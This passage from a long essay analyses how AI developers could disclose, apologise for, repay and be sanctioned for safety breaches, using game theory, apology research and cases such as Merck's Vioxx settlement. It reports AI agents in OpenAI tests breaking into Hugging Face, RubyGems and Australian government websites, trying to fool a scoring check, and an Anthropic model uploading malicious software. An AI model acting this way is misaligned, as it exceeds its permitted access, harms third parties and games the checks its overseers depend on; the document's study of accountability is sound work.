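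Self-interest doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour as well after 30 July. Anthropic had already received credit for coming forward, and could have described the fourth incident without saying that its explanation of the first three had been too generous. Preparing for METR's inquiry may have added some pressure, since METR might have found the same faults, but Anthropic had invited that inquiry itself. Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said the company should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us".

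The motives probably overlapped, and companies don't need pure motives to cooperate in a repeated game. Anthropic tightened its own safeguards after its rival's failure, when it could have used the failure as a selling point or as an excuse to relax them. A response like this can spread good practice, just as retaliation spreads breaches, provided that the next company to disclose a failure doesn't suffer much more than those that stay quiet.

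### What makes a disclosure credible

OpenAI went public quickly, a day after connecting its models to the attack. But a company with poor monitoring can disclose a failure soon after discovering it and still be long after the failure began. The American reporting scheme for pilots addresses this by counting from when the pilot should have noticed the error. On that basis, OpenAI's time to report that it was losing control of its tests would have started by 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

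Speed also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic attributes its incomplete search and overconfident explanation partly to its wish to disclose quickly. AI developers could publish a preliminary report and then a final one, as air accident investigators do, if they clearly separated what they knew from what they were guessing. OpenAI's early claim about "all evidence" did not make that distinction. A correction should then count in a company's favour, especially when it makes the company look worse.

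Giving outside investigators access improved both companies' accounts, even though neither company gave them complete freedom. METR and Redwood found the gaps in OpenAI's first set of records by checking a small sample. Anthropic found its fourth incident before METR began investigating, because it had to assemble the evidence for someone else.

A developer's disclosure is also weaker evidence of candor when the victim has already reported the incident and may identify the developer. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could not count on staying hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers think a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive. A candid company always discloses, while a secretive one discloses 90% of the time if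 it expects the victim to identify it and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Disclosure would then raise observers' confidence that the company is candid from 50% to only about 53% if the company expected to be identified, and to about 91% if it didn't.

By this measure, OpenAI's admission about the warnings in May and June is better evidence of candour than its announcement of 21 July. Hugging Face could not have known that OpenAI's staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. But state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's had subpoenaed the company days before the report appeared, so these facts might have come out anyway.

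## Apology: when admitting fault restores cooperation

After OpenAI disclosed what its models had done to Hugging Face, outsiders knew roughly what had happened but still had to guess how the company would behave next time. An apology is meant to help with that guess. The speaker describes the breach, as in a disclosure, but also calls it wrong and accepts the blame, which gives listeners some reason to expect better behavior in future.

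### The parts of an apology

In 1981 the psychologists Barry Schlenker and Bruce Darby defined an apology as an "admission of blameworthiness and regret for an undesirable event". Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, adopt this definition and add a promise about future behaviour to the usual ingredients. A developer that has broken a safety norm would make a full apology by:

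- naming the wrong, which means saying what it had promised and how it fell short;
- accepting responsibility for the failure;
- expressing regret;
- promising a specific change.

Suppose a restaurant owner has served meat that sat at 9°C when his own plan required 5°C. If he says the thermometer broke, he is explaining the breach. If he adds that nobody could have noticed, he is excusing himself, because he admits the event but not the blame. If he insists the meat was cold enough, he is denying the breach. He apologises only if he says that he served unsafe meat, that checking the thermometer was his job, that he is sorry, and that he will check it every morning. An explanation can strengthen an apology, because a promise to change means little from someone who doesn't know what went wrong. But a long explanation can also distract listeners from the fact that nobody has accepted blame.

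### Why free words carry little information

If apologizing has no downside, a company that broke a safety norm on purpose will apologize as readily as one that broke it by mistake, so listeners can't use the apology to tell the two apart.

Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, built a model of this problem, and Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, give a simpler version. A customer deals with a firm that may or may not be trustworthy. She gets a bad result, which could come from the firm's character or from bad luck. The firm decides whether to apologise, at a cost κ. She then revises her opinion of the firm and leaves if the alternative looks better. The firm will apologise if

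π × (the increase in the chance that she stays) > κ,

where π is the profit it expects from keeping her.

A trustworthy firm expects more profit from keeping a customer because she may stay for years, while an untrustworthy firm will probably disappoint her again soon and lose her anyway. Suppose keeping her is worth 100 to the trustworthy firm and 20 to the untrustworthy one, and an apology raises the chance that she stays by 30 percentage points. The apology is then worth 30 to the trustworthy firm and 6 to the other. If it costs less than 6, both firms apologise and she can't tell them apart. If it costs more than 30, neither does. If it costs between 6 and 30, only the trustworthy firm apologises, so she can correctly infer from an apology that the firm is trustworthy.

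The apologizer's sacrifice need not be money. In a column for VoxEU, Ho recommends flowers, "the more expensive the better", and suggests that "I'm sorry – it wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective apology because it requires the least sacrifice. A promise to improve can hurt the apologizer later, because a customer who hears one will judge the next failure more harshly.

The model also predicts that apologies work best when the listener is unsure about the speaker. A developer would gain little from apologising if most people already considered it reckless or if everybody trusted it.

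### How much an apology has to cost

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, calculated how much an apology must cost when parties to an agreement sometimes break it by accident. In their model, 100 players meet in pairs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates pays a cost, c, of 1 and gives the partner a benefit of 2, so two cooperators get 1 each per round. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the partner loses 1. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a pair plays ten rounds on average.

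Before the first round, either player can propose an agreement to cooperate throughout, for a small set-up fee. Players make mistakes, and in the noisier version they do the opposite of what they intended 10% of the time. A player who has defected, by mistake or on purpose, can apologise by paying its partner an amount γ, and the agreement continues. If it doesn't apologise, the agreement ends and it owes compensation of δ = 4. Players copy the strategies that earn the most.

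When apologies were impossible, the most successful players cooperated until the agreement broke and then took revenge by defecting in every remaining round. Adding apologies helped only if apologising reduced the apologiser's payoff by enough. The table gives the payoffs per round, excluding the set-up fee, when one player defects and apologises in every round.

| | Apology costs 0.5 | Apology costs 2 |
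|---|---|---|
| The player who keeps defecting and apologising gets | 1.5 | 0 |
| Its cooperative partner gets | −0.5 | 1 |
| Each would get from mutual cooperation | 1 | 1 |

If each apology takes 0.5 from a player's payoff, a fake apologiser makes 15 over ten rounds, compared with 10 for an honest player. If each apology takes 2, the fake apologiser makes nothing. The two players earn the same when the amount an apology takes (γ) equals the amount cooperating takes (c), because a player who defects saves exactly c. In the simulations, when γ was below c, fakers took over the population and there was less cooperation than when players could only take revenge.

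An honest player might defect by mistake in the first of ten rounds. If it pays 2 to apologise, it earns nothing in that round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. If it refuses, it keeps the 2 it gained but pays 4 in compensation, and its partner never cooperates again, so it finishes at −2. While the apology payment γ is below the compensation δ, the player loses less by apologising than by breaking the agreement, even ignoring future rounds. Above δ, apologising is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. Apologisers did best when γ was between c and δ, but in the noisier version they continued to dominate until γ reached about 7, since players will give up a lot to save a valuable relationship.

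In the game between AI developers, a company gains 2 points by dropping a safeguard while its rival keeps one (5 instead of 3). A company that apologises would therefore have to lose more than 2 points by doing so, which in practice means more than it saved by dropping the safeguard. The model makes apologies look more effective than they may be, because it assumes that players see every defection. If a developer could hide half of its breaches, it would apologise only for the other half, so it would have to lose more than 4 points with each apology.

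Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) explain in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* why the same sacrifice also deters a faker more than an honest player. In their game, each player gets 2 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If the game is expected to last another 19 rounds, an honest player who apologises successfully gains 1 point in each, or about 19 in all. A faker gains 2 points, by getting 3 instead of 1 in the next round, and then has to apologise again.

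Rosenstock and O'Connor also show that an apology can require less sacrifice from the apologiser if it is hard to fake. Companies can let outsiders check their admissions against internal records, which makes it harder to apologise for a small fault while concealing a large one. In this model, though, a population of players who always defect is stable, and a few apologisers can't convert it.

### Late rides and bad reviews

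Halperin and colleagues tested Ho's model on 1.5 million Uber customers in 2017. They selected the 5% of trips with the longest delays in six large American markets, usually those that arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after the app's estimate. An hour after the ride, some customers received one of three messages by email, some received a $5 coupon, and some received both. A control group received neither. One message began "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated". In another, Uber conceded that the estimate was wrong, and in the third, it said it was working hard to give reliable arrival times. The researchers then tracked each customer's spending for 84 days.

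The messages alone had no clear effect in the first week. Customers who received the third one, with its promise to improve, spent about 1.6% less than the control group over eight weeks, though this result was borderline. A coupon with the first message raised spending in the first week by about 1.5%, even after subtracting the coupon's value. But a coupon without any message did just as well, so the increase seems to have come mostly from the money. The messages may have been too weak for a fair test, since "Oh no!" is barely an admission of fault. A coupon sent right after a bad ride had more effect than one sent at a random time, which suggests that customers took it as more than a discount.

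Some customers received another apology after each second or third late ride. These repeated apologies made matters worse than fewer would have, especially when they included a promise to improve. This fits the idea that a promise raises the standard by which customers judge the next failure.

An earlier field experiment by Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2010) seems to point the other way. They worked with a large eBay seller in Germany whose customers had left neutral or negative ratings. The seller apologised to some customers and asked them to withdraw the rating, and offered others €2.50 or €5 to withdraw it. About 45% of those who received an apology did so, compared with 23% of those offered money. But the seller was asking for a favour, and payment for removing a bad review looks like a bribe. Customers could also withdraw a rating without losing anything or trusting the seller again.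 Uber's customers had to risk another late ride, which is closer to what a developer's rivals risk when they keep a costly safeguard after that developer has dropped it.

In 2009, Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found that people judged an apology more sincere when it had cost the apologiser more. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues add that people were more likely to forgive after a costlier apology. These findings don't show that people who make costlier apologies go on to behave better.

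### Incompetence, dishonesty and deceit

An apology is also an admission, and its effect on trust depends on the kind of fault admitted. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) asked people to play a manager and watch a videotaped job interview with a candidate accused of having filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Viewers trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied the accusation when it was one of incompetence, but the reverse was true when it was one of dishonesty. This is probably because competent people sometimes make mistakes, whereas admitting to even one deliberate fraud suggests a willingness to deceive.

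By this finding, Anthropic would have gained from apologising for its missing filters, because the omission looks careless. xAI had a weaker incentive to apologise for releasing a model that exceeded its own dishonesty limit, because it would have had to admit disregarding a rule. This is unfortunate, since rivals most need a company to acknowledge deliberate breaches. But Kim and colleagues also found that an apology worked better than a denial if evidence of guilt emerged afterwards. xAI had published both the limit and the score, so a denial would soon have been disproved.

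Schweitzer and colleagues studied what happens after a deliberate deception. Each of their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds with a partner whose moves the researchers had scripted. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a note from the partner promising to return $12.

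Before the third round, some partners apologised ("I really screwed up. I shouldn't have done that"), some promised to return $9 every time, some did both and some did neither. Among participants whose partner had not deceived them, the promise alone raised the share who passed the money in the third round by an estimated 58 percentage points. The apology alone raised it by 6 points, which could have been chance. By the sixth round the promise made little difference, because participants who had received no message had also seen their partner behave well and begun to trust again.

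Deception did more lasting harm. Among participants who received no message before the third round, those their partner had deceived were still 36 points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round. A promise raised deceived participants' trust in the third round by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, even with an apology, a promise and consistent good behaviour, but they are extrapolating from seven rounds.

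Like the partner's note, a safety framework is a written promise that others rely on. A developer that knowingly breaks it may therefore gain less from an apology than one that had promised nothing. A new promise will also help less, since people have just seen the developer break the last one. To regain trust, it would need a long record of good conduct that others can observe.

### Apologies between AI agents

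AI models now act for people and companies, and sometimes deal with one another. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied whether models cooperate after apologising. They ran 8,640 short games with four models. In each game, they told two copies of the same model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

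GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 often apologised after it cooperated and its opponent cheated. In the 30 such games where the models had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then defected.

In a second experiment, a model could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty points. The table covers games in which the apologising model had just defected against a cooperator.

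| Model | Apologies with compensation, out of 30 | The apologiser then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

Both copies of Claude cooperated in 9 of 16 games after an apology without payment, and did so less often after an apology with payment. The theory that costly apologies are credible could still be right, because the compensation only changed the numbers in the text that the models read before their last move. The game then ended, so neither copy had a future relationship to protect, which is what makes a costly apology worthwhile for an honest player in Ho's model. The study is a good reason not to rely on an AI agent's apology, with or without compensation. It is not evidence about the companies that built the models, because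 their apologies come from executives and lawyers with real money at stake.

### How OpenAI and xAI worded their admissions

In its first statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI said its models were responsible, explained how they had got in and promised stronger protections. It also acknowledged that it had intentionally left some safeguards off for the test. But it expressed no regret. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" of a kind it expected to become more common, and thanked Hugging Face for its help.

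The statement of 26 August came much closer to an apology. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be". It acknowledged that it had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests, and that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. Its promises, such as the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, were specific enough for an outsider with access to check.

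The expression of regret and the naming of the wrong were still weak. The words "sorry" and "apologise" do not appear, and OpenAI expressed regret more about the event and its models than about its own choices. Naming the wrong means comparing what happened with what the company had promised to do, but OpenAI did not say whether it had broken any promise and left that comparison to its critics. By calling the incident a "warning shot" for "the world", it also made the failure sound partly like a discovery about AI in general.

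Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the accompanying report "corporate" and thought that OpenAI still saw the problem as mostly routine. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but had since concluded that its models were resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This is a more serious admission, because better safeguards can fix a security problem but don't remove a model's tendency to look for ways around them.

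OpenAI can apologise plainly. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that the company had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent conversations but had not told the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He named a specific omission, attributed it to his company and expressed regret.

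xAI's best-known apology has the opposite weakness from OpenAI's August statement. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. Four days later xAI wrote that "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". The regret could hardly be clearer. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and had exposed the bot to extremist posts by users, and it said it had removed the faulty code. But it did not explain why nobody had tested the update properly or who had approved it. It had also promised better checks on changes to Grok's instructions only two months earlier, after the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. By July it was in the position of Uber with a customer whose second ride is late, and another promise may have reminded people of the first.

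Neither company gave up much by making its statement, so its regret has to be judged by what else it gave up. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" to its research. However, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) points out that OpenAI may have covered its investigation by moving computing power within its existing research budget. OpenAI would also have paid for much of the security work even if it felt no regret, because the agents had broken into its own systems too. The expense is therefore weaker evidence of regret than its size suggests.

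### Does an apology invite lawsuits?

OpenAI had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Fortune notes that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, that the law is unclear about whether an AI agent counts as an extension of its developer, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus Hutchins, the cybersecurity expert who criticised OpenAI's first announcement, told Straight Arrow that the offence depends on hacking a website "knowingly". Any admission about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, could therefore matter in court. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was also unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent". That puts the incident closer to incompetence than dishonesty,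 and Kim and colleagues found that apologising works best for failures of competence.

American rules of evidence also give companies a reason to promise repairs rather than admit fault. The other side in a lawsuit can usually use a company's admission of fault against it, but generally can't use its later repairs to prove negligence. A company can therefore describe its repairs at length with little legal risk, and OpenAI wrote far more about repairs than about blame in its August statement. Whether lawyers shaped the statement that way is not public.

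Doctors, too, have long feared that an apology could be used against them in court. In a column quoted in Boing Boing's *Economics of apologies* (2014), Ho reports that 36 American states had passed laws to encourage doctors to apologise, on the theory that patients often sue because they are angry that nobody apologised. These laws keep some or all of an apology out of evidence. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", and may not protect a doctor who adds "I made a mistake".

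The evidence on these laws is mixed. Ho and Elaine Liu compared states that adopted them with states that did not, and found that the laws sped up settlements and reduced payments for the most serious injuries. But in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi used claims data from a large malpractice insurer and found that the laws did not reduce doctors' liability overall, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to an error she would not have noticed.

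Hospitals that did more than apologise have had better results. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Despite fears that this would bring more lawsuits, Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that they fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop.

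The risk an AI developer takes by apologizing depends on what the victim already knows. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did, so it would have learned little from an apology on 21 July that it could not have learned anyway. But nobody outside Anthropic would have known about its missing filters, so an apology for them could have started a lawsuit that the company would have avoided by staying silent.

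Legislators could extend apology laws to AI developers, so that an admission of fault couldn't be used as evidence in court but the underlying records could. More companies would then probably apologise. But an admission is believable partly because it exposes the speaker to a lawsuit, and by Ho's reasoning an apology that can't be used in court conveys less about the speaker's sincerity. A developer with this protection would have to show its sincerity another way, such as by paying for the harm or letting outsiders check its account.

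## Restitution: making good the harm and giving up the gain

When a developer decides to pay for its breach, whom it should pay and how much depend on whether its aim is compensation or disgorgement. Compensation makes up for what the victims lost. Disgorgement, a legal term, means handing over what the wrongdoer gained, even if nobody lost that much.

The harm and the gain differ even in the prisoner's dilemma. If A drops its safeguard while B keeps its own, A gets 5 instead of 3 and B gets 0 instead of 3, so A has gained 2 and B has lost 3. If A gives 2 to charity, it is no better off for having cheated, but B is still at 0. If A pays B 3, B recovers its loss and A ends with 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by keeping its safeguard.

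### A release four weeks early

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a four-week test, and the developer skips it and releases its model four weeks early. (All the figures here are invented.) The model makes $50 million a week in profit, so the early start is worth $200 million. The developer also saves $5 million on the test and wins customers worth another $45 million from a rival. No accident happens and nobody is visibly hurt.

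Compensation would cost this developer nothing, or close to it, because nobody can show an injury. Disgorgement would cost it $250 million.

If developers expected to pay only for harm that actually occurred, skipping the test could be profitable. Suppose skipping it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, well below the gain. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected payment is only $20 million, and its victims bear the rest. Disgorgement removes this incentive without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster. But it takes only the gain, since taking more would be punishment, so a breach that might go undetected is still worth trying.

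OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was the opposite case, with a known victim and almost no gain. OpenAI found that its agents' efforts did not raise their test scores, because its scoring software never ran the check they were trying to fool. Compensation matters much more there than disgorgement, which would recover little, perhaps the cost of the monitoring that OpenAI had not applied to the test.

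### What a developer can still repair

A developer cannot undo a risk that has already passed, and American courts usually require an actual injury before they award damages, so most people exposed to an untested model would have no claim to money. They may still be able to ask a court to stop the conduct. In September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the non-profit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. The only loss it claims is the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

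Outside court, the developer in the example could offer several things.

| Remedy | What it repairs | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying its next release by four weeks | Gives up the time it gained | Announce a date four weeks too early, then "delay" to the real one |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends any continuing risk and stops the profit | Withdraw a model it was about to replace anyway |
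| Running the skipped test while outsiders watch | Shows how large the risk was | Choose an easy version of the test, or allow too little time |
| Sharing safety findings with rivals | Repays those who kept the norm and lowers future risk | Publish what everyone knows and keep the useful part |
| Paying into a common fund | Pays to protect the public from similar risks | Pay in its own products, or count money it had already promised |

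The late test should come first because it takes few resources and its result affects everything else. If the model fails, the developer has to withdraw it. If the model passes, the public learns that the risk was probably smaller than it might have been, but the developer still has its four-week lead.

Delaying a release comes closest to reversing that lead. Outsiders have to measure the delay from a release date the developer set before anyone noticed the breach, and it counts as restitution only if the developer was otherwise free to release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards in testing. OpenAI was following a safety rule, so the cancellation was not restitution for earlier failures.

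Withdrawing a model can also be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. OpenAI had never planned to release the internal model it shut down after the intrusion, so it lost a research tool but no sales. Regulators have sometimes demanded more. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But withdrawing a popular model also hurts innocent customers who have built it into their own products.

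There is already some evidence that rivals can use shared findings. Anthropic based one of its safety tests on parts of OpenAI's intrusion. It also published, for others to study, the full record of its own most worrying incident, in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. In another of the new tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Other developers could run tests like these before releasing a model.

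The common fund is the remedy whose value a developer can most easily overstate. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the commitment consists of subsidised access to its own security models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. If a company valued such access at its list price but could supply it for a fifth of that, $1 billion of access would cost it $200 million, and some recipients might become paying customers. OpenAI announced the programme alongside its new Astra model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. The programme may do a lot of good, but it would be better for a developer that owed restitution to pay cash and let somebody else decide how to spend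 it.

### Paying thousands of victims: Merck and Vioxx

Even when a risk does injure people, it may be impossible to tell whose injuries it caused. The drug company Merck had this problem with Vioxx, a painkiller that about 20 million Americans had taken before Merck withdrew it in September 2004. A trial had found that patients on Vioxx suffered heart attacks, strokes and similar events 1.92 times as often as patients on a placebo. At that rate, 48% of the events among users (0.92 of every 1.92) would not have happened without the drug.

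But heart attacks are common, and no doctor could tell whether a particular patient's was among the 48% that the drug caused. American civil courts normally ask whether a drug more likely than not caused the injury. If the 48% average were the only evidence, every claimant would narrowly lose, even though the drug had caused almost half of their injuries.

Merck fought the cases individually and won most of those that reached a jury. In November 2007, facing more than 26,000 lawsuits, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion without admitting fault. Of this, $4 billion was for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes. Claimants did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused their illness. They had to show that:

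- they had suffered a heart attack, sudden cardiac death or a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel;
- they had received at least 30 pills;
- they had received enough pills to suggest they were still taking the drug in the 14 days before they fell ill.

An administrator then gave each claim points, with more for younger people, long-term users and those with the worst injuries. Smokers and people with high cholesterol got fewer because their illness was more likely to have another cause. About 50,000 people enrolled and about 33,000 qualified, for an average of roughly $147,000 each before lawyers' fees, which the judge capped at 32%.

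The law professors Howard Erichson and Benjamin Zipursky argued in *Consent versus Closure* (2011) that the deal left clients without a real choice. Merck could withdraw unless 85% of claimants joined. Lawyers who took part had to recommend the deal to every eligible client and, where ethics rules allowed, stop representing any who refused.

Merck also seemed to get off lightly. Some analysts had predicted a bill of up to $50 billion, and Merck's shares rose on news of the settlement. The settlement equaled about two years of Vioxx sales, and Merck had sold the drug for five years. In 2011 it paid another $950 million to resolve government charges over how it had promoted Vioxx. Neither payment was meant to take back everything Merck had earned from the drug.

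An AI developer could pay victims by category, as Merck did, without asking each one to prove what caused the harm. It would need an equivalent of the pharmacy records that showed who had taken Vioxx. The best equivalent is usually the developer's own logs of what its models did, so an outsider would have to check them. People who were exposed but not harmed would get nothing, just as Vioxx users without a qualifying illness got nothing from the settlement. That includes everyone in the early-release example.

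### Did OpenAI compensate its victims?

There is no public record that OpenAI has paid Hugging Face anything. A private payment is possible, but neither company has announced one.

On 25 July 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request and that Hugging Face had not sued. The computing power was meant to help everyone who uses Hugging Face build cyber defences, so Delangue was asking for something closer to a common fund than to compensation for his company's losses.

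The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owed depended on the cause. If AI agents had escaped by themselves, the whole field had a new problem to pay for, but if an engineer had set up the test badly, OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". This lets a careless company off too easily. Hugging Face had to clean up the same damage either way, so the cause affects only whether OpenAI also owed something to the wider industry.

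OpenAI did provide help in kind. It joined the forensic investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's own report and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models' cyber abilities. During the attack, commercial AI tools had refused to analyse the intruder's code because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to review more than 17,000 actions. The programme might prevent this problem next time, but it doesn't compensate Hugging Face for the work its staff did in July.

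OpenAI showed some of the records to outside investigators but did not publish the full set. It had some reason to be careful. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that a public version might have to omit passwords and details of exploitable flaws, though researchers could study the agents' behaviour without them.

The public record shows no payment to other affected parties, including RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had to suspend new accounts in May during an attack that researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Anthropic says it notified everyone its models had affected, but its summary of the incidents mentions no payment.

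The Australian government got the most from OpenAI. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and affected three other agencies' sites. The public learned of this only in September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote "We are sorry" and conceded that it should have handled its response better. It offered the agencies dedicated support, an Australian task force and money for cyber defence. But the money was to come from the $1 billion fund that OpenAI had announced more than three weeks earlier. Unless OpenAI enlarges the fund, Australia's share will leave less for other countries, and OpenAI will spend little extra to make amends.

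OpenAI has paid compensation when the loss was easy to price. After ChatGPT was down for about 16 hours in 2025, it refunded Korean subscribers about 6.4% of their monthly fee, or $1.29 on a $20 plan, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Begins Compensation for 16-Hour ChatGPT Outage* reports. Sixteen hours is about 2.2% of a month, so the refund was nearly three times the value of the lost time. OpenAI knew who its subscribers were and what they had paid. A stranger whose systems an agent enters has no contract with OpenAI, so there is no agreed price from which to calculate compensation.

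### Should restitution come before readmission?

Suppose A drops its safeguard once, and B then goes straight back to cooperating. A gets 5 points from that round and 3 from every later one, so it ends up with 2 more points than if it had always cooperated, and it has reason to cheat again if it expects B to respond the same way. If A must give up those 2 points before B cooperates again, it gains nothing from the breach. This is the main argument for requiring restitution before others treat a developer as a member in good standing.

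B also needs a reason to resume cooperating. In the textbook game, A can repay B only by keeping its safeguard for a round while B drops its own. Each then has a total payoff of 5 from the two rounds, but the public has faced an unguarded model twice. A real developer can instead repay the other in money, computing power or research while both keep their safeguards. Like the apology payment γ, restitution gives B some evidence that A doesn't plan to cheat again.

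The most obvious difficulty is measuring the gain. Company records can show what a developer earned in four weeks, but not what its lead was worth if the lead also helped it train the next model. Developers could avoid much of the dispute over amounts by agreeing on a rough schedule in advance, such as a week of delay for each week of testing skipped. Merck used a similarly rough points system to settle tens of thousands of claims that courts would have taken decades to try.

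A rich company may also barely notice the payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement came to less than 1% of its value. Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* reports that other writers then sued Anthropic and several competitors, complaining that AI companies should not be able to dispose of such claims at "bargain-basement rates". A jury could award up to $150,000 for each work if it found the infringement wilful. These are copyright cases, but a developer could also treat payments for safety breaches as the price of breaking the norm, as companies sometimes treat fines. Delay is harder to dismiss because it costs the developer more when the model is more valuable.

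But if the developer in the example waits four weeks, every competitor gains four weeks on it, including any with worse safeguards, so competitors would have a motive to allege breaches. Even a genuine victim can have an interest in the remedy beyond compensation. The day after Delangue posted his requests, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open AI models for cyber defence, with Hugging Face as a founding member and OpenAI outside it. The computing power he wanted would have served the same cause. His claim may still have been fair, but somebody other than the victim or a rival should set the amount, as the administrator did for Vioxx.

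Requiring restitution could also discourage companies from admitting mistakes, though less than it might seem. A company that made an honest mistake has usually gained little from it, so it would have little to give up beyond compensating anyone it hurt. Anthropic, for example, would owe little for its missing filters beyond the repairs and searches it has already done.

Full payment can take years, however. Merck needed more than three years after withdrawing Vioxx just to reach a settlement, and AI developers could not suspend cooperation on safety for that long. They could instead readmit a developer once it had run the tests it skipped, begun any required delay, and placed the disputed money with a third party, who would hold it until someone independent decided the amount owed.

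## Sanction: how severe and how long a penalty should be

A developer that only hands back what it gained from a breach has lost little by trying. A sanction adds a further loss, which is meant to deter both that developer and any others watching from future breaches.

Suppose a restaurant has served meat that it kept too warm. Refunding the diners is restitution. An angry diner who breaks the restaurant's windows is taking revenge, and he may keep breaking them after the restaurant has improved. If the council charges $50 for every warm day and does nothing else, it has set a price, which a busy owner may decide is worth paying. If the council closes the kitchen for a week, and will close it for a month next time, it has imposed a sanction. The same sum can be a price or a sanction, depending on whether the conduct is still against the rules after the wrongdoer has paid.

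### How large a penalty has to be

The usual rule comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice that people make by comparing what they gain with what they expect to lose. A penalty deters a breach if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain.

Take the developer that skips a four-week test and gains $250 million by releasing its model early. The table shows the smallest total payment that would make skipping the test unprofitable. The first $250 million of that payment is restitution, and the rest is the sanction.

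| Chance of detection | Total payment needed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 25% | $1 billion | $750 million |
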